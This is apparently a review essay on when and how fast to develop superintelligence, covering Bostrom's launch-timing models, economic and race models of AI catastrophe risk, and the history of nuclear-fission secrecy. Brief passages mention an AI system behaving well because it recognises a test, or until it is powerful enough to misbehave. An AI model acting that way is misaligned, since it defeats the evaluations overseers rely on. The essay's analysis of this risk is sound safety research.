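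The recommended wait depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the table gives a wait of eight months. If superintelligence added only twenty years of life, the same formula would give nearly eleven years.

### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom then supposes that people discount future years at 3% a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is now worth only about 33 years of present life, while forty years is worth 18. Because the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have, the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes the exact length of the long life almost irrelevant. When a reader complained that 1,400 was arbitrary, Bostrom could reply that in the fuller models even a billion years would not make immediate launch the best choice in every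 case.

If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, impatience partly works the other way, because every year of waiting postpones the improvement. Risk aversion favours caution again. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, and Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. Adding the assumptions one at a time gives these waits:

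| Initial risk and yearly fall | No discounting | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | now | 29.1 years | now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

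People's values affect the choice of launch date most when safety research is slow. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, values make the difference between launching today and waiting 29 years, but if it falls by 10% a year, they shift the date by less than five years. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces this risk.

A short wait can still end in a very dangerous launch. With all of Bostrom's adjustments, a risk of killing everyone that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% on the best launch date. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is 47.9%. On these assumptions, launching at those risks would still be rational for existing people.

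### Hurrying to AGI and then stopping

The pace of safety research may change once AGI exists. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterward, they can study the AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for 0.3 years, by 25% a year for the next year, by 5% a year for five more, and by 2% a year after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years with AGI, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause between having AGI and launching it is 9.4 months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 95% it is five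 years.

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward. At an initial risk of 50%, the best plan is to build AGI now instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years. His figures imply that this raises the risk at launch from about 20% to about 26%. Getting the benefits five years sooner justifies the extra six percentage points of extinction risk for existing people, but not on the impersonal view. At an initial risk of 80%, even existing people do better to keep the original date for AGI and pause for 2.2 years once it arrives.

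Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the decision-maker should build the system quickly and then pause once it is finished. The pause is easier to defend than the hurry. If safety research speeds up once the system is finished, a pause is attractive on either view, though the impersonal view favours a longer one. The case for hurrying depends both on that speed-up and on placing a high value on a few years of existing people's lives.

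He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk starts at one of seven equally likely levels from 1% to 99%, and researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The decision-maker updates on each result and chooses whether to launch or continue, so the solution is a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date.

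Testing always helps in this model, but it doesn't always make the launch safer. In the scenario with five years before AGI and 10% yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because a run of good results makes an early launch worthwhile. These calculations assume that the decision-maker knows how informative the tests are. A system that behaved well because it recognised a test would produce the same good results and lead to an early launch without being any safer.

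Bostrom doesn't present this as a policy recommendation, because nobody controls the date and attempts to change it could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or move the work into secret military projects. It might also create an overhang, a stock of unused hardware and know-how that lets capability jump suddenly when the pause ends. Some such risks are reasons to pause late and briefly, while others, such as the pause becoming permanent, matter only if superintelligence is worth having in the end.

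### Objections to leaving out the future

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and objects first to the choice of subject. Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one moral view, but Häggström thinks he is responsible for what he chose to publish now and what he put off. Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey, in which readers take away a bold claim and the author retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does state the restriction to existing people in his subtitle and again near the start. But he doesn't attach it to the surgery comparison, which works only under that restriction because a heart patient's death, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent future generations from existing.

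Häggström's second objection is that most people don't want what Bostrom's model maximises. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a shot at living to a thousand, they would find the question absurd before they would name even 1%. His third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he finds shockingly elitist. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

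Readers of the forum version raised similar points, and Bostrom replied to some of them. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered", but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament" of several views, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments act more as though they were benefiting their current citizens than all possible future people. A commenter who supported him pointed to falling birth rates and the small sums spent on preventing extinction. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. That seems right, and it matters how much the recommended wait changes when people care about the future only a little.

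One commenter calculated this for the simplest timing model. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, existing people maximise their life expectancy, at about 1,120 years, by launching after eight months. If they are willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of all future generations, they can wait eleven years, when the risk is about 6% instead of nearly 19%. People with this attitude would not launch within four years in any of the cases in Bostrom's table. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so even modest concern for the future is enough to justify waiting for a much safer launch. Someone who gives the person-affecting view most of the seats in the moral parliament could therefore still reject the launch date that is best on that view.

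Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people killed. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is then exactly as good as the certain death of a randomly chosen 97%, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors to continue the species. Bostrom replied that the inequality appears only when life expectancy rises, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. His reply is fair up to a point, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy isn't enough to judge such a gamble.

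Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom models a medical breakthrough that happens without superintelligence. In his scenario where AGI is available now and the launch risk is 80%, cutting mortality to the level of healthy twenty-year-olds before launch lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years, and to nearly 34 at a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so the main results leave it out. In his replies, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. He also agreed that if people were safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

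### What growth is worth

Economists usually start from income instead of lifespan. Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run a kind of AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

The standard way to write the value of an income C is

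(C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

or the logarithm of C when θ = 1. A higher θ means that extra income loses its value faster, which also makes people more averse to risk. Measure income so that life is just worth living at C = 1, and suppose that AI would raise it from 10 to 100. With θ = 0.5, people should accept up to a 76% risk of extinction for this. With θ = 1 they should accept 50%, and with θ = 2 only 9%. With θ = 2 even infinite wealth would justify no more than 10%, because the value of income has a ceiling and people at C = 10 are already near it.

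*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model where extinction risk rises along with consumption. With θ above one, a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. The planner tolerates much more when θ is at or below one, and the amount depends far more on how fast the economy grows. Impatience has no clear effect, since a planner who discounts the future cares less about both later extinction and later wealth.

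So greater wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction, at least for people who are already comfortable. Longer life is a stronger reason, because additional healthy years lose value more slowly than additional dollars. When Jones assumes that AI can also reduce mortality, the tolerable risk rises greatly, which brings his result closer to Bostrom's.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the technology's possible harms. The case for going slowly depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmless and worth 10 a year for twenty years, and a 50% chance of causing a permanent loss of 150. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 25. Waiting two years for conclusive evidence has an expected value of 90, because people then adopt the technology only if it is harmless. If they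 could undo the harm after losing 15, adopting at once would have an expected value of 92.5, slightly better than waiting. But if the evidence comes only from use, people learn nothing by avoiding the technology entirely, and it makes more sense to start with a few uses where a failure would be tolerable.

Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that faster economic growth might increase humanity's chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the short run. Rich people gain less from another rise in consumption and have more to lose by dying, so richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety. Humanity may now be in an especially dangerous period, able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could get humanity through this period sooner.

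Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) distinguish, much as Bostrom does, between state risk, which accumulates the longer we stay in a dangerous state, and step risk, which comes from the transition itself. Faster growth reduces only state risk, so it can lower total risk if most of the danger is state risk and people spend more on safety as they get richer. The argument for faster growth is weaker for superintelligence, where much of the danger lies in the transition.

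### Which month to spend

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) combines the two kinds of risk with a stock of safety knowledge and asks when in the development of AI a pause would do the most good. His numbers come mostly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judges that, at full speed, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take eighteen months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan infers from its other judgments that a month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of all later danger. His results show what follows from these judgments, and he says they aren't estimates.

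The value of a month's pause is the danger that its research removes from the rest of the path, minus the danger of standing still for a month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% is a hazard of 1.386. For a pause at the start, the value of a month is about

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

The value of pausing falls steadily as AI develops and becomes negative after about sixteen months. By then the existing system is dangerous to keep around, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. If developers pause for twelve months at the start and move the computing power for capability research into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

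Stronger systems might make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, and knowledge gained from weak systems might become outdated. Gan tests both possibilities. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still at the start. If half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time moves to the second month, but the gain is negligible. Waiting doesn't help much unless both are true. In that case, the best pause begins in month nine and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

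*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also favours starting early. In its model, concentrating extra safety research at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with spreading it evenly. But the model assumes, as Gan does, that a twelve-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, so it is not independent support.

Waiting also has less of a downside than it seems to if computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario it quadruples in a year, so a developer who starts a year late can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The same growth could instead produce an overhang. Gan's plan works only if the developer keeps to the original pace when it could go much faster.

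Even then, a year's delay may not be enough. Gan supposes that a regulator wants to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling of about 5% and delay development by no more than a year. The danger from the final system is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about 17 months, which is within the 30 the regulator has. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no schedule could meet both limits.

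Bostrom wants the pause to come after AGI exists, while Gan's basic scenario puts it well before. They differ partly over how productive late safety research is, but more over how dangerous a finished system is before launch. Bostrom assumes it does no harm while researchers study it, whereas in Gan's model just operating the final system is so dangerous that a pause at that point would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in its first month. A late pause is attractive if developers can contain an AGI well enough to experiment on it safely. If they can't, they have to pause earlier, while their systems are still weak enough to control.

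## Race models: what competition does to the order

A developer without rivals can wait as long as it calculates is best, but when there are rivals, waiting may only let somebody less careful launch first. Capability can therefore arrive before control even if every developer would prefer the opposite. Developers know about this pressure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, calls for shared standards partly to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety".

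### Two teams and a shortcut

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

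A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff drops to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut safety too. Once both are at 0.9, their chances are even again, but each has an expected payoff of only 0.45.

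Both teams still gain by cutting further. A small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut costs ε/n, because one of n equal teams wins one time in n and then bears the extra risk. The gain equals the cost at

s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes out above 1. For the two teams it is 0.5. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team has a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both were completely safe. Neither can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

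### More teams, more enmity, more information

The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
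| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

A high µ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety, which makes every race safer. Enmity (e) makes races more dangerous. Extra teams do too, except that they can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take most of the risks and seldom win in a large field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

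Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close. If capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leading team can choose a safety level only as high as its lead, so a leader at 0.8 with a rival at 0.6 chooses 0.2. When µ = 1, the average gap between two teams is a third. The average safety level is therefore also a third, which gives the 67% figure.

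That result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races that the lower-scoring state can win. They call a race more "decisive" when a given lead raises a state's chance of winning by more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves that chance more. In their main example, which has high enmity, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, public information is safer because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and those that discover a narrow one gain little by cutting corners.

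They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal that nobody could inspect, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles in a hurry. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration and doesn't test the theory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a loser's tests can go wrong too. If both teams in the worked example contribute equally to the danger, each chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A careful team now gets only half the benefit of its own care, and the rest depends on its rival.

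### How fast rivals go

In these models, teams choose how careful to be but not how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competing laboratories to the model Gan used for timing a pause. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

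| Case | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

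The common rule in the table maximises the labs' own joint payoff, so they would be better off following it. Under this rule, they would accept another month's delay whenever it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, whereas a racing lab requires at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, and 7.5 because a month's delay sets it back in the race.

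The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race this hard. If they did, it implies that a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and it shows how much a common rule would then change.

A single lab that adopts the slow pace achieves much less than a rule for every lab, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Better safety research also helps less than one would expect, because the labs in Gan's model respond to it by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the original pace, but only to 66% at the faster pace.

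### Slowing down if the other does

Real developers can watch each other and react, but none of the models so far allows this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model applies Carlsmith's condition, that the frontier must stay inside the safety range, to two self-interested firms.

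Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both slow from full speed to the safe pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), since each benefits when the other slows. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α. Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so that these costs are 0.5 and 1. Then there are three possibilities, depending on the effective rate of disaster in an all-out race:

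- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because racing pays better even for both together.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that doesn't.

In the middle range, firms can sustain the slowdown if each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races permanently after any breach. The threat works only if firms discover breaches soon enough. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and the longer the lag before release, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that in much of the middle range cooperation fails once the lag passes a certain length, but that cooperation survives any lag when the danger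 is high enough.

So transparency, which was a hazard in *Racing to the Precipice*, makes conditional restraint possible in the newer model. The results differ because teams in the older model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. AI companies respond to each other all the time, so the newer model seems the better guide for them. But its assumption that safety advances at the same pace whether or not the firms slow down may not be true.

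### Would a state want to win?

The usual argument for a national race to superintelligence is that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise and argue that it makes racing irrational. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the race ended. A system able to overpower any army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

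They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to race whatever the other does. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This result depends on the lone racer's payoff. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not help. A government that expects to control the system, and isn't worried about who will run it, might well value winning alone that highly.

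Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might build a system it fears. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. If the United States cares only about its own survival, it will build. If inspections brought the 20% below 10%, it would hold back.

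Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe must be before states prefer a moratorium. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues value a safe win at 1, total defeat by the rival at 0, and a catastrophe at −C, where C can be any size. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses runs none.

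Under the formulas, two equally capable states race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, where a mutual pause is stable but neither state would pause alone. From about 8.9, a state would pause alone. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

An unequal race is harder to stop because the laggard has less to lose. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both states race or both pause, it prefers to pause even if the laggard races. But the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

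Pausing has an unusually good outcome in this model, though, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. If a pause might end without a method of control, it would be worth less, and the thresholds would be higher.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seems to contradict all this. In that paper, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, however terrible it is, because a loss that is the same whether a country moves first or second gives it no reason to prefer either. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because a state in their model lowers the risk by pausing. Frightening governments about superintelligence should therefore slow them only if they also believe that their own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely.

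### Spending a lead on safety

If close races are the dangerous ones, a careful developer might try to get far ahead and then use the lead for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that the company Mechanize sponsored, applies the idea to firms. Decker argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. A company that pauses alone too early, on this view, gives up its lead while the danger is still small.

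The models partly agree. In the public version of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 at e = 1 and 0.4 at e = 0.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may even let its rival catch up completely if safety isn't too far behind and both will then keep to the safe pace.

But it matters how the developer gets its lead. A developer that uses its whole lead launches when its rival would have. Suppose it is 60 months from superintelligence and its rival is 66, so it can take up to 66 months without losing. It then sprints and cuts its own time to 42 months, but the rival responds by speeding up to 54. The developer's lead has doubled to twelve months, yet it must now launch within 54 months, a year less than before. Only slowing the rival gives the developer more time, because going faster never delays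 the rival's arrival and brings it forward if the rival reacts.

The best defence of developing AI quickly is the idea behind Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that a month of safety work is worth more at the end of development. Twelve months of safety work with a finished system might be better than eighteen without one, if the developer can keep the system contained during that time.

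Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its lead this way. They argue that a race takes time and resources from safety research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it, and they see little sign that the current American administration would use a lead to work on alignment. They also think that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence but could feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying it already is. Katzke and Futerman add that the lead disappears if spies can steal the leader's work, but that the rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

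A large lead doesn't always make the state behind more cautious, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of this work found that a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high, which is also when rivals most want a lead.

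### If carelessness costs its owner, or safety sells

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is equally bad for everybody. If a winner whose AI failed also faced a penalty of its own worth half the prize, then with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the safety level each team chooses would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. A penalty as large as the prize would make both completely safe. Similarly, in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% if each lab counted all of the hazard its own research adds, instead of a third of it. Liability law could create such penalties for failures that courts and companies survive. It can do little about worse failures, except by making developers more careful with the weaker systems that come first.

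Some experiments suggest that people take risks even when only they would bear the loss. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe development earns more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last choice. The effect of being behind matches what the models predict, though players in a laboratory game risk far less than a company or a state does.

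The other assumption to question is that safety always slows a team down. Suppose that precautions make the product more reliable, and that the resulting sales and investment offset a fraction b of the slowdown. The equilibrium safety level is then µ / ((1 − b)en). For the same two teams, it rises from 50% to 67% if a quarter of the slowdown is offset, and to 100% if half is. Even a partial commercial return could therefore end the race to the bottom, but only if it comes from the precautions that prevent disasters. Customers will pay for a system that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, because until then it looks like a good product.

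## The historical record: technologies where safeguards came first, late or never

Race models can show when rivals would gain by holding back, but not whether people ever do. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back several technologies they thought dangerous. The record shows who had to agree, what they did with any time they gained, and why the restraint lasted or collapsed.

Bostrom's principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones was for years discussed mostly by people worried about existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, which has relied heavily on getting low-emission technology ready sooner. They would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk, where possible, and give priority to three kinds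 that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by one of the co-authors, has examples of each:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
- Defensive technologies leave it as it is and reduce the harm. Seat belts and airbags do this for cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

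A method of giving AI systems the right motives would be a safety technology, and stronger computer security would be a defensive technology. An AI system that only designs drugs could be a substitute for a general one.

Solar power shows that money can change when a safer technology becomes affordable. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. But solar power is catching up with fuels that were in use long before it, and coming late still helps only because climate damage builds up gradually. *Differential technology development* (2022), the first version of the paper, says that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. It would be of little use that late if most of the harm came at once.

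Encryption is a better example of putting the safeguard first. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption in use today, so cryptographers designed replacements before anybody could build one, and the United States published its first standards in 2024. The cryptographers had plenty of warning, because a mathematician had worked out in 1994 how such a computer would break the encryption. But the new standards protect only the networks that have switched to them.

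Warnings are often less clear. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger is part of what defines a technology, as in experiments meant to make a virus spread more easily. He expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to foresee. AI is one of these, but he still thinks it is clear that AI safety methods should come first.

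### Keeping fission out of the journals

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anybody knew how to make one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* draws on the participants' letters and later interviews. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. Szilard expected people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

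The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger much more concrete. If a uranium nucleus released enough neutrons when it split, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. In New York, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep such work quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

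On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was the only one outside Columbia University testing whether fission releases neutrons. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he urged that nobody publish if it did. The letter Weart describes was more tentative, saying that physicists should perhaps prevent publication and that Szilard would send a cable if they agreed on anything. After weeks without a cable, the French team published its discovery that fission does release neutrons.

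Szilard and his friends then drew up a more careful plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Physicists who held back would keep the credit for their discoveries, so they would have much less reason to race. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists agreed to the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Fermi still disliked secrecy but had asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers.

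Joliot refused in early April. According to Weart, a press report had wrongly suggested that an American team had already made his group's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Joliot also believed in open science, needed results to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everybody would keep a pact promoted by two refugees. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact. In both accounts, one apparent breach was enough to make him refuse. The French then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany used it to alert their governments.

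A pact that needs every member's cooperation is fragile even if most members are reliable. If each has a 10% chance of breaking it, independently of the others, a pact among five holds 59% of the time and a pact among twenty only 12%. Sandberg discusses this problem as the unilateralist's curse. He also points out that the same effect helps protective technologies, since one willing funder is enough to start a safety project.

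Secrecy succeeded a year later, after war had broken out in Europe. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could probably serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he withheld it when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he didn't realise that it did. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had missed the connection to fission, published the first step of that route.

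The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a review system. Journal editors sent papers they had doubts about publishing to his committee, which decided whether to publish them. Participation was voluntary, and physicists ran the system without the government. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release them.

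The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to scarce heavy water instead. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the German decision was reasonable. Using modern data, they put neutron absorption at 7.7 millibarns for the best German industrial graphite, 4.1 for the purest American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke and needed its remaining coke to make steel. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from the secret figure that pure graphite could work, but they would still have had none.

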